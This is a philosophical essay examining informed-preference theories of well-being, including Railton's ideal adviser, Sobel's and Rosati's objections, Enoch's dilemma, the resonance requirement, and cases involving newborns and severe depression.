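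The ideal adviser theory builds this change into its formula. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means, and calls the resulting person A+. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself. Norlin (1995) treats "What is good for me?" as a question about what "my fully informed self" would have me pursue.

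Railton gives a reason for the change. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since he has all there is. But it would be absurd to conclude that A has no interest in learning anything. If A+ imagines himself back in A's position, he may well want to know more.

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen if he goes without them. So Lonnie-Plus might want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least want to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. The facts he considers include Lonnie's existing tastes and ability to acquire new ones.

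The caviar case requires this. Griffin's adviser knows that he wouldn't appreciate caviar tonight and wants him to have something else. The adviser could also recommend training his palate, if the later pleasure would be worth the effort. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who might love music if he knew more about it but may feel nothing for it now. Zhuang doubts that the enthusiasm of David's informed self gives him any reason to go to a nearby music festival. An adviser who attends to David's present condition needn't send him there, and could suggest an easier way to find out whether he likes music.

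### The contemptuous adviser

The adviser's knowledge of A does not guarantee goodwill towards him. Heathwood points out that Griffin's informed self might find the ordinary Griffin's ignorance and poor taste pathetic. The informed self might think that if he were ever that uncultivated, someone should shoot him, or at least give him the caviar anyway. In the first case, the theory seems to imply that being shot would be good for Griffin.

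Shemmer traces the difficulty to the adviser's instructions, which don't ensure that he wishes A well. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's aims but nothing about the neighbour's good. An informed self who wants leisure for himself and drudgery for his actual self would likewise show only that he has a perverse desire. A person can be fully informed and pursue his aims efficiently without wishing other people well. Philosophers expect the adviser to wish A well because he is, in some sense, the same person as A, but this shared identity doesn't guarantee it once their aims have diverged.

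Railton's wording partly avoids this problem. The adviser must say what he would want if he were in A's place, and most people who expected to wake up tomorrow as someone less educated would still hope for a decent day. But the wish to be shot also meets this requirement, because it is a wish about what should happen to oneself in that condition.

Railton foresaw a similar difficulty. He concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his present feelings about himself or about A, and he treats this as a measurement problem. Making someone fully informed may disturb the interests one is trying to find out about, much as an opinion survey can disturb the opinions it samples. On this view, contempt is interference that one should correct for. But to correct for it, one has to know which of the adviser's wants reflect A's interests and which are side effects of the idealisation.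 It is hard to see how to sort them without some idea of what A's interests are.

### Why adding benevolence looks circular

The obvious remedy is to require that the adviser be benevolent. Richard Arneson, whom Heathwood quotes, puts it as a stipulation that the adviser's only aim is to advance the well-being of the person advised. This gets rid of the contempt, but Heathwood thinks it makes the theory viciously circular, and Shemmer agrees. The argument runs as follows:

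1. An account of what makes things good for a person may not rely on a prior notion of what is good for that person.
2. On the amended account, something is good for a person because a fully informed and benevolent adviser would want them to have it.
3. To be benevolent towards someone is to want what is good for them.
4. So, on the amended account, something is good for a person because an informed adviser who wants what is good for them would want them to have it.
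5. The amended account therefore relies on the notion it has to explain.

Premise 1 applies to any theory of what well-being consists in, and it is the reason for the rule against building value judgements into "fully informed". Premise 2 is just the repair. Premise 3 is how people ordinarily understand benevolence. The conclusion follows from the three premises together.

The repaired formula is also compatible with every rival theory. A hedonist can agree that a benevolent adviser would want whatever is good for A, and add that this is pleasure. Someone else can agree and add that it is knowledge and friendship. Besides, the adviser knows only non-evaluative facts. If he doesn't know what A's good consists in, he can't tell what to want for A, however benevolent he is. If the theorist tells him, the theorist must already have an account of A's good.

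A defender's best reply is to reject premise 3 and describe the adviser's goodwill without mentioning well-being. We can recognise a mother's care for her child by her distress when he suffers, her pleasure when he is happy, and her readiness to help him get what he wants. A psychologist could identify that attitude before anyone had settled what well-being is. But the description has to include some responses and leave out others. An adviser who responds mostly to A's pleasure and pain will recommend what a hedonist would, while one who mainly wants A to get what he wants will agree with the actual-preference theory.

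Taking the concern from A himself would fit a preference theory better. Most people already care about their own futures, each in their own way. The theorist could stipulate that the adviser keeps this concern while gaining knowledge, so that any contempt produced by the idealisation doesn't count. The formula then contains no notion of well-being, and the caviar snob can no longer wish Griffin harm. The difficulty is with people who already despise themselves. A deeply depressed man may believe that he deserves to suffer, and if his self-hatred doesn't depend on any factual mistake, his adviser will share it. Most of us would say that he needs help, but the theory could not support that judgment.

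Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser may give only advice he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. Suppose an informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He may sincerely want his counterpart to convert too, but if he can't show him that converting would be reasonable, his wish doesn't count. The same constraint would rule out the advice of an adviser who had only scorn to offer in support of the caviar. The constraint doesn't mention benevolence, but Griffin needs someone he can trust to look after his interests. If looking after his interests is what makes someone reasonable to trust, the theory is circular again. Shemmer doesn't think the constraint fully rescues the adviser theory either, and argues that even its most coherent version doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

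Another defence accepts premise 3 but denies that the adviser's wants make anything good. Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances give him an interest in clear liquids, and that this interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. He compares the adviser to an ideally informed physicist who estimates how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. The laws of physics explain the physicist's estimate, which plays no part in explaining the decay. If the adviser only indicates A's good, there is nothing wrong with describing him as benevolent, because we can describe an indicator by what it indicates. But the defender then has to say which facts about a person constitute their good, without relying on the benevolent adviser to pick them out. That seems easy in Lonnie's case, because he will feel better if he drinks, but a hedonist would give the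 same explanation.

Zhuang also argues that Railton's account may be circular even without the benevolence requirement. If outsiders can't tell what David's informed self would want for him, Zhuang claims, then what is good for David ultimately depends on what David thinks is good for him. This argument is less convincing than the objection about benevolence. Other people's ignorance of what an informed David would want doesn't show that he would form that want by first judging what is good for him. People often want to hear a piece of music without any view about whether it will benefit them.

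## Whether a fully informed self can be defined, and why its preferences would count

Every version of the informed-preference theory assumes that a person could have a fully informed self, and that what this self wants bears on the person's good. In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could have all the information the theory requires. In 2005 David Enoch asked why someone who thinks a person's good depends on that person's attitudes should want to improve those attitudes at all. A theory that requires only a little information is less vulnerable to Sobel and Rosati's objection, but its defenders still have to answer Enoch by explaining why even that information matters.

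### One judge for every possible life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. The informed self would have to rank every life the actual person could lead. Sobel claims that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. In Sobel's example, someone trying to compare all the first kisses they might have had could experience only one of them as a person who had never kissed anyone.

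The simplest way to acquaint one person with many lives is to have them live the lives one after another. Suppose the orphan monk's informed self spends forty years as a gardener and then enters the monastery. He learns what the monastery is like for a retired gardener, who may find it restful or stifling. But the actual monk has never lived anywhere else, and his informed self needed to find out what the monastery is like for him. Reversing the order would spoil the test of gardening instead. Write $E(L_k)$ for what the $k$th life would be like for the actual person, who has lived none of the others. The informed self needs $E(L_k)$ for every life, but what he gets is

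$$E(L_1),\quad E(L_2 \mid L_1),\quad E(L_3 \mid L_1, L_2),\ \dots$$

where the bar means "after having lived". Only the life he happens to start with is sure to come through undistorted.

Sobel therefore considers a model with amnesia. The informed self forgets each life before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. In a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author distinguish two objections Sobel makes to this model. One is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. While the monk was in the monastery, he may have found evening prayers absorbing partly because he knew nothing else. When his memories return, he can recall being absorbed, but he also recalls a thousand other evenings, and the prayers may seem dull to him. He has to judge all the lives from this later point of view, which he didn't have while living any of them.

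The other objection is that the process might drive the monk mad. A theorist could stipulate that he stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the monk to speak for him would go mad, and then there would be no suitable judge. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper, the writer gwern dismisses this worry as anthropomorphism because an ideal judge needn't have the weaknesses of ordinary people. That reply would be fair if any powerful mind could be the judge, but the theory needs the monk's own preferences, and a temperament that can take in a thousand lives without strain may not be his.

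Sobel has two further objections that don't depend on amnesia. First, a person's outlook changes with age, so the monk at twenty and the monk at sixty have different informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one self's preferences against the other's, which is much like comparing the preferences of two different people. Second, Sobel thinks an informed self who has known the best possible lives might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. The informed self could reach this conclusion without contempt, by judging the ordinary life by how far it falls below the others, as people might judge their own lives after an accident that left them with severe mental damage.

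### Rosati's changed self

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin reviewed the same year, starts from the requirement that a person's good connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how uncomfortable she makes them, her informed self has to feel for them. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what this more sympathetic person wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, expresses the intuition behind this argument, that the ends by which we judge how well a person's life has gone must not be completely alien to that person.

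Norlin says that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question. That doesn't quite answer Rosati. People often ignore good advice, so the woman's indifference alone wouldn't show that her adviser is wrong about her good. But the adviser's wish depends on a capacity the woman lacks, and it is unclear why such a wish should count as hers.

Rosati also doubts that the informed self is a coherent idea. Someone who chooses between attending sympathetically to other people and staying deliberately obtuse is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An informed self who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one to the other that no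 settled personality would be left to prefer either. As Norlin points out, Rosati shows that attempts to imagine such a self run into serious difficulties, not that it is impossible. Those difficulties are still a problem for a theory that defines a person's good by what this self wants.

Beaulieu (1997) defends the full-information theory against another of Rosati's arguments. Rosati says the theory identifies a person with their current motivations, so it can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. Someone may hold an ideal that conflicts with most of what now moves them. Beaulieu replies that the theory should count such ideals among the person's motivations. This helps only if the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, because her sympathetic adviser then speaks for a motivation she already has.

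### Asking for less information

Sobel has since become more hopeful. In a review of his collection *From Valuing to Value* (2016), Bramble describes a postscript in which Sobel suggests that the theory may need only comparisons between pairs of possible futures. If a fresh informed version of the monk makes each comparison, none of them has to know more than two lives. Bramble doubts that anyone could build a reasonably detailed ranking this way. One reason for doubt is that the judges may disagree. If one prefers the monastery to the kitchen, another the kitchen to the garden, and a third the garden to the monastery, the comparisons don't produce a ranking. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis gwern summarises, adds a points system to deal with ties and cycles like this one. He accepts that the ranking may be slightly imprecise, as our rankings of ice cream flavours are.

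Comparing lives in pairs gives the judge less to do but doesn't remove the hardest part of the task. Sobel's problem arises with just two lives that each include a first kiss, and Rosati's with just the sympathetic life and the obtuse one. The theorist would still have to return to the amnesia proposal or explain how one person can appreciate both lives.

Sobel's other suggestion is to measure each life separately, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it. A life might score 74 per cent without anyone having to compare it with another. Bramble objects that people can't have well-informed preferences about how their lives are going without knowing a good deal about the lives they might have led. The percentage also doesn't reflect how much a person wants. Someone with three modest wishes who gets them all scores 100 per cent, while someone who gets 74 of a hundred things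 they care about deeply scores lower. Adding up the strengths of the satisfied desires could correct for this, but the result would be close to Heathwood's actual-preference theory.

Another reply is that a judge doesn't need first-hand acquaintance with a life to assess it. In a 2006 thesis, Anton Tupa argues that ordinary factual knowledge is enough, without taking up the life's point of view, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Someone can know that they would love pineapple without having tasted it, if a reliable friend says so. But this is a fact about how they would respond to the taste. A hedonist would say it matters because it predicts enjoyment, and an actualist would say it matters because it predicts what the person will want once they are eating. Tupa's judge can do without the experience only by relying on someone's report of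 it or on a prediction.

The more promising reply limits the information to what bears on a particular choice. The man with the cherry allergy doesn't need to know what it is like to be a pirate. He needs to know what the pie will do to him. The theorist can't define relevant facts as those that bear on his good, since that would be circular, but can define them by their effect on his preferences. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two options, and let $K$ be a body of facts that he could take in. $K$ is enough for the choice if

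$$x \succ_{K'} y \quad \text{for every larger body of facts } K' \supseteq K \text{ that he could take in,}$$

and also for $K$ itself. In other words, he prefers $x$ once he knows $K$, and nothing more he could learn would change his mind. Facts can offset one another, so the condition has to cover further facts. Learning about the allergy may put him off the pie, and learning that rain will cancel the hike anyway may bring him back to it.

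For some choices there may be no such body of facts. The more the monk learns about gardening, the more it may attract him, until a vivid reminder of the chapel draws him back, and he keeps switching without ever settling. The theory then ranks neither life above the other. A commenter on gwern's outline, torekp, thinks this is acceptable, because a good definition of baldness doesn't sort every head into bald or not bald either. That is reasonable when the two lives are about equally good, but less satisfying if the theory mainly fails to rank choices that transform a person, which are often the ones people most want help with.

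Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning that the person is not emotionally distressed and knows whatever information is available. Norlin concludes that Rosati's arguments threaten only theories on which a person knows everything about their options, and that she might accept a theory based on what the person is capable of knowing. A modest theory can limit which facts count for a given choice, but it has to include those nobody yet knows. The philosopher Don Loeb objected in 1995 that restricting the facts to the science of a person's own day would make their good implausibly relative to what was known at the time. A man who took up smoking in 1900 had no way to learn how dangerous it was, but his ignorance did not make smoking any better for him.

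### Enoch's dilemma

Suppose a theorist has found a suitable body of information. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asks what entitles a subjectivist to use it. He compares informing preferences to maintaining a watch. People charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time and the watch may get it wrong. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, this maintenance would have no point.

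Subjectivists think that a person's attitudes make things good for them. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel 2025), Wall uses this role to distinguish subjective theories, which let attitudes determine what is good for a person even if those attitudes have no warrant. Enoch raises a dilemma for subjectivists who appeal to informed preferences. If they add information so that people's preferences will track what is good for them more accurately, something other than those preferences already determines what is good, and the theory is no longer subjective. If they have no such aim, they seem to have added the information only because the simpler theory, based on actual preferences, had an embarrassing implication, which is ad hoc.

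One reply Enoch considers is that the informed version gives the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but many theories could be designed to give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. David Lewis had pointed out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that value exists independently of their wishes and that imagination helps them detect it.

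He concedes that his argument doesn't work against theorists who aim to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. This is a large concession, because Brandt was openly revising the concept when he proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired", and Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that Lewis and Railton also offered their theories as revisions.

### Seeing the option as it is

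Sobel himself replies that information lets a person see what an option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that any of them ought to. The only thing the test tracks that is independent of the person's preference is how each flavour tastes to them.

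Informed preferences work the same way, in Sobel's view. The theorist wants the person to have clearly in mind the non-evaluative facts about what each way of living would be like. For example, a woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel allows that she wants the marriage, but she wants it as she falsely imagines it, and she would lose the desire if she pictured it accurately. In a sense, then, her desire isn't for the marriage she would actually get. If wanting a thing is what makes it good for someone, a subjectivist has a reason to prefer desires that respond to the thing as it actually is.

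He also thinks Enoch misdescribes the motive for idealising. A common complaint about informed preferences is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted to rig a theory to give particular answers would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to predict.

Sobel discusses a weakness in the ice-cream test. It may seem convincing only because everyone assumes that the taster wanted a flavour they would enjoy. In that case the information just tells them how to get something they already wanted, and a theory of actual intrinsic desires, such as the one Donald Hubin defends, can explain its value. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this explanation, because Enoch demands a justification for privileging intrinsic desires as well. That is a good answer to Enoch but not to Hubin, who could agree with everything Sobel says about ice cream and still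 deny that anyone needs to appeal to idealised desires.

The cherry pie case raises another difficulty. The man knows exactly what cherry pie tastes like, so if he wants only the taste, he is mistaken about what will happen afterwards, not about the object of his desire. Sobel can say that the man is comparing two evenings, one with the pie and the illness and one with neither, and that he has a false picture of the first. This reply seems right for preferences between whole courses of events. But it means the justification applies more easily to preferences than to single desires, so it is less useful to a theorist who counts each desire separately, as Brandt did.

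Enoch also says that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to suit the person as they actually are. Sobel doubts that this favours actual desires. Visitors to an unfamiliar town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and would not find a dish alien just because they had never thought of ordering it. People also sometimes feel alienated from their actual desires, and Enoch's default view would count even those. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

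### Recovering what a person values

Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different purposes idealisation can serve. He argues that subjectivism's central commitment requires theorists to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most have. He proposes using idealisation to recover what a person really values, rather than to determine what they would come to want with more information or experience.

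Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, has a strong urge to smoke, but he has decided to quit and would rather have that wish satisfied. A theorist who favours the wish to quit has to work out which of Jack's attitudes express what he values, but needn't give him new tastes or show him new lives. If that is the purpose of idealising, a subjectivist can use Enoch's own comparison with the watch. The procedure can be more or less accurate because there is a fact for it to get right. That fact is about Jack's attitudes, which a subjectivist thinks are the source of Jack's good.

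This works only if there is a definite fact to recover. Behavioural economists who look for an "inner rational agent" beneath people's mistaken choices make a similar assumption. If Jack values quitting on Sunday night and smoking on Monday morning, with equal conviction, the theorist has to choose between them. A theorist who chose quitting because it is healthier would be back on the first horn of Enoch's dilemma.

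### How much information these answers justify

Sobel mentions one argument for requiring full information. The job of reason is to find out what is true, and desires can't be true or false, so a person's most rational desires are those they form with complete and accurate beliefs. On this view, every further truth makes the person a better judge, including truths about lives they would never consider. Sobel sets the argument aside because it doesn't fit what subjectivists have asked for. Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

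Sobel's main justification supports a more modest condition than full information. People choosing between two jobs need an accurate picture of both, and most other truths would add nothing to it. The condition becomes extreme only when the theorist asks for a ranking of every life a person could lead, since the judge then needs an accurate picture of each. Sobel says an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast". So if his 1994 argument was right, his 2009 reply to Enoch can't justify the full-information theory. It can still justify informing people about the options they face, when they can take the information in.

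Dorsey's proposal seems to need even less information, only enough to find out what people value and apply those values to their circumstances. The two justifications therefore disagree about people who would come to love something they now care nothing for. The orphan monk doesn't value gardening, so on Dorsey's account there may be no value for information to uncover unless he already values something gardening would give him, such as being outdoors. On Sobel's account, gardening can be better for him if an accurate picture of it would make him prefer it. Anyone who follows Sobel has to accept that something can be good for the monk even though he has no desire for it.

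## The argument that a benefit must engage the person's own attitudes

Many philosophers would refuse to say that gardening is good for the monk while he has no desire for it. They usually appeal to a passage in Railton's 1986 essay "Facts and Values". Railton doubted that every value judgement about a person must engage that person's own attitudes. But he thought that whatever is good in itself for someone must connect with what that person, if rational and aware of the facts, "would find in some degree compelling or attractive". He wrote that denying this would mean holding "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

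The resonance requirement says that a benefit must engage the person's own attitudes. An example from Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* shows its appeal. Ann finds her job tedious and meaningless, her family manipulates her, and her religion only shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but it would be strange to insist that Ann's are good in themselves for her when nothing about them attracts her.

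Preference theorists rely heavily on this idea. Fletcher, whom van der Deijl quotes, considers it the best rationale for their view. Some people are drawn to preference theories because they want an account of value that fits a scientific picture of the world, but hedonists and list theorists can want that too.

### From resonance to preference

Railton's remark does not mention constituents of well-being. To reach the conclusion that preference is one, a preference theorist has to add several steps:

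1. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless it engages them.
2. A thing engages a person only if they have a favourable attitude towards that very thing.
3. The attitude must be one they actually have, not one they would have if they were informed.
4. If nothing can be good in itself for a person without such an attitude, then the attitude is part of what makes things good for them.
5. So a person's actual favourable attitudes, such as their preferences, are part of what makes things good for them.

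Hedonists and list theorists have to reject the conclusion, but they can do so without rejecting premise 1. Ann's case doesn't help decide between the theories, because a hedonist will also say that a job she gets no pleasure from is not good in itself for her.

### Actual and hypothetical attitudes

Railton's own words don't support premise 3. He wrote of what a person *would* find attractive, and Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, takes him to mean a kind of desire under idealised conditions. On that reading, gardening could meet the requirement even if the monk dislikes the idea, as long as his informed self would want it for him.

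A defender of premise 3 can reply that hypothetical attitudes don't prevent the alienation that worried Railton. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes an open and trusting man whose wife has been having an affair with his best friend for years. His informed self learns of the affair and may become guarded and suspicious, and may then want things that don't suit the trusting man and that he would hate. If we tell the trusting man that these things are good for him, we seem to treat him much as we would treat Ann if we praised her job. Railton's adviser might avoid this mistake, because he has to consider what it is like to be the trusting man. But his advice would still come from someone with a different character.

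Roger Crisp gives another argument for actual desires in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being. If a person gets something they would want only if they were informed, it satisfies none of their actual desires. Crisp thinks that a theorist who still calls it a benefit really holds an "objective list theory with a desire-based epistemology". On that theory, the thing is good for the person whether or not they want it, and their informed desire is only how we find this out.

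Crisp is right that nothing has been satisfied, but it doesn't follow that the informed desire is only evidence. A joke that nobody has heard yet can already be funny, and its being funny plausibly consists in the fact that people would laugh if they heard it. An informed-preference theorist can say something similar about what is good for the monk. Crisp allows that a hypothetical desire might ground a thing's goodness in some such way. But he would class this as a metaethical theory, a theory about the nature of value, and says it is best to reserve the name "desire account" for theories that require actual desires.

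The two theories also disagree about cases. Suppose the monk would not want to learn any astronomy, however much he knew about what learning it would be like. A list theorist who counts knowledge as a good will say that some astronomy would be good for him anyway, and an informed-preference theorist will say that it wouldn't. They could not disagree about this if they differed only about how to find out what is good for him. Crisp's argument therefore doesn't show that informed-preference theories are really list theories. It is more effective against theorists who adopted a preference theory because of the resonance requirement, since a desire that the monk never has doesn't connect him with gardening.

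Premise 3 leaves open when the person must have the attitude. Lin's article against the need to idealise, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, proposes a view called Same World Subjectivism, meant to accommodate Railton's and Sobel's reasons for idealising. As the name suggests, the attitudes that matter are those a person has in the same possible world as the thing we are assessing. This fits the summative theorist's reply about the monk, which counted the desires he would have as a gardener. Same World Subjectivism seems to be the best version of premise 3 because it needs no adviser and doesn't make the monk's good depend on what he can imagine from inside the monastery.

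### What counts as being engaged

"Engages", "resonates" and "fits" are vague words, and subjectivists often use them interchangeably. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that no way of stating the idea behind them does the work that subjectivists want from it. Alwood's paper shows how such a criticism can go, by separating four claims that philosophers have made under the name of resonance. Each gives a necessary condition for something to be good in itself for a person:

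| Claim | The thing is good for the person only if | Alwood's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | it suits them | Too metaphorical to count against any theory |
| Authority | they deem it good, by an authority they have over their own good | Assumes what objectivists deny |
| Alienation | they are not alienated from it | False on every theory |
| Affect | it does not leave them emotionally cold | Open to hedonists as well |

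Alwood's argument about alienation depends on the example of John, who is convinced that nothing can benefit him unless it brings him closer to God. Some of John's ordinary desires are satisfied, but he insists that this does not benefit him. A preference theorist has to say that it does, and that John is wrong about his own good. If he makes this mistake constantly, he is substantially alienated from what is good for him. Alwood thinks that any theory must allow for someone like John, because anyone can be dogmatic about a false view of well-being.

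This is a good objection to subjectivists who say that people are sovereign over their own good. It is less damaging to Railton's idea, because John wants the things he gets but is wrong about whether they benefit him, whereas Ann sees nothing attractive in her job. Alwood finds it plausible that nothing can be good for someone who is *completely* alienated from it. But he points out that this doesn't favour preference theories over hedonism, because a person can hardly be completely alienated from their own pleasure.

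Kelley (2024), in *The new internalism about prudential value*, argues that even a real favourable attitude may not be enough to make something good for a person, since their negative attitudes can also alienate them from it. Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, wants a cigarette, but he may also be disgusted by his smoking. If his attraction has a strength of 3 and his disgust a strength of 7, his net attitude is −4. Kelley proposes that something is basically good for a person only if their net attitude to it is positive, so the cigarette would not be basically good for Jack. A hedonist could reply that any pleasure Jack gets from the cigarette is still good for him, and that his disgust is separately bad for him.

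### Must the attitude be towards the thing itself?

Premise 2 requires a favourable attitude towards the very thing that is supposed to be good. So does Dorsey's version of the resonance requirement, which says that a thing is good for someone only if they have the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo objects by asking us to imagine a person who is constantly enjoying themselves, whether eating, dancing, reading or playing, but who never values enjoyment. On many ways of spelling out Dorsey's requirement, the enjoyment does this person no good and their life is no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall, which is very hard to believe.

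Part of the problem is that valuing is a demanding attitude. Ordinary wanting can be too undemanding to replace it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good about having the radios on. In one sense he wants to turn them on, since he is motivated to do so, but success doesn't seem to benefit him. Ann is in a similar position when she goes to a meeting she considers pointless. She must have some motivation to go, or she would have stayed at her desk.

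Fanciullo therefore proposes the Engagement Constraint, under which a thing is good in itself for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling in them. The feeling can be a pleasure, a liking, a mood or a desire with some warmth in it, and it doesn't have to be about the thing itself. Someone who has had a lot of joy and affection from friends meets the condition even if they place no value on friendship. Ann doesn't meet it, because she gets no such feeling from her job, family or religion.

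People sometimes say "this is good for you whether you like it or not", which seems to conflict with any such requirement. *The Missing Desires Objection* replies that they usually mean things useful to the person. A patient who takes unpleasant medicine doesn't want the medicine but does want to get well, and an athlete who hates training still wants to be strong and to win. The reply is fair in both cases, but it doesn't settle what to say about a patient who has no desire for health. List theorists think health is part of her well-being too.

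### Goods a person has never heard of

If a benefit required a prior desire for the specific thing, no one could benefit from a pleasant surprise. Suppose a woman hears a song on the radio that she didn't know existed. *The Missing Desires Objection* defends a hybrid theory, but a pure preference theorist can also use its reply. If the woman already has a general desire for aesthetic experience, the song satisfies it, so she can benefit without having desired this particular song.

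This reply works for music lovers, but being captivated by a song also seems good for someone who has never cared for music. It would be artificial to attribute a hidden desire for aesthetic experience to them just to save the theory. A preference theorist can instead say that the listener wants the song to go on once they are hearing it. That is an actual desire at the time of the benefit, which is all the best version of premise 3 requires. Goods that a person has never heard of are therefore a serious problem only for a theory that requires the person to want them beforehand.

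### Newborns

In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin argues that we should test theories of well-being, even those meant only for adults, by what they imply about newborns. Things clearly can go well or badly for a newborn, but it can't value anything or form a view about how its life is going.

Lin develops the argument in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* with an infant called Baby. Lin calls a theory "sophisticated" if only a fairly complex mind can have what it counts as good. One example is a theory on which things are good for you because you value them, where valuing a thing involves believing it is good. Hedonism and the basic desire theory are "simple", because they require only the capacity for pleasure or desire. No sophisticated theory can be true of Baby. Defenders of the theory about valuing can say that it becomes true of him once he can value things.

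Lin then considers what happens when Baby becomes able to value things. Suppose Baby's days contain 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain (the numbers are invented), so that on a hedonist count he is at +9. When he gains the ability, he doesn't value anything for a while, and his pleasures and pains stay the same. If the sophisticated theory now applies to him, nothing is good for him any more, and his well-being falls from +9 to 0 at best. It isn't plausible that he could lose so much merely by gaining an ability. Lin concludes that sophisticated theories are not true of adults either.

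*In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft paper, accepts that different subjects need different theories. It defends Disjunctive Subjectivism, the view that your well-being depends on your judgements about what is good or bad for you if you can make such judgements, and otherwise on your desires. The part about desires is meant to cover infants. The part about judgements is meant to avoid a paradox that the philosopher Ben Bradley raised for desire theories. Suppose a woman's strongest desire is for her life to go badly. If it is going badly, her desire is satisfied, which makes her life go better, and then the desire may no longer be satisfied. As a result, a desire theory sometimes can't determine how well off she is.

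The draft also defends the view against Lin, but the case of Baby is awkward for it. Applying the theory of judgements to him only after he has made some would just delay the fall in his well-being. If he has a red ball and his first judgement is that it is good for him, his well-being might fall from +9 to +1. To prevent this, the theorist would have to keep counting his pleasures or simple desires alongside his judgements, and then the theory for adults would include the simple theory. Fanciullo adds that we seem to mean the same thing by "good for" when we talk about an infant's happiness and our own. He also notes that the philosophers who propose separate theories already sympathise with a strong resonance requirement, so others have little reason to follow them.

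A theory based on simple desires escapes the argument about Baby, but only if newborns desire everything that is good for them. A baby crying for milk seems to want it, though a newborn may be unable to have preferences in the strict, comparative sense. It is less clear that a baby enjoying a warm bath wants anything, unless pleasure consists in having a desire satisfied, as Heathwood believes. The bath still seems good for the baby, so premise 2 is plausible only if "favourable attitude" includes merely liking something.

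### Severe depression

Adults can also lose their attitudes. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, discusses the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's description of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks, stopped eating and washing, and no longer reacted to threats or punishments. Tully argues that some people in this state have no desires at all. If so, they have no desires to satisfy or frustrate, and a desire theory implies that they are neither well nor badly off. It also seems to imply that freedom would not benefit them and a beating would not harm them, which Tully finds absurd.

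Tully considers several ways for a desire theorist to avoid this result. One is that the prisoners might have a second-order desire, a desire to have desires again. But a mistreated animal could fall into the same state without being capable of such a thought, and the state would still be bad for it. Another is that the prisoners' informed selves might want them to be free. Tully replies that an informed self's desires must derive from those the person already has, so someone who wants nothing would still want nothing after learning that the war was nearly over. Brandt would not have accepted this, since his test counts desires that arise from vivid exposure to facts. Even so, a desire that only an informed self has would not satisfy premise 3.

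Tully thinks desires a person no longer has don't affect their well-being either. As a child he wanted to listen to bad pop music from the mid-1990s, but hearing it now would do him no good. If discarded desires could still harm people when frustrated, every adult who once hoped to be an astronaut would be worse off for not becoming one.

The most promising reply is that the prisoners still have desires, but depression keeps them from showing. Many desires are dispositional in this way. Someone can want new skates for months without often thinking about them. When people recover from depression, most of their old desires return, which would be surprising if the illness had destroyed them. Tully answers that many desires don't return and that people may rebuild others slowly. He also doubts that satisfying a dormant desire benefits the person. He doesn't think he would benefit from being served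 lasagna, his favourite food, if he were depressed and had lost his taste for it.

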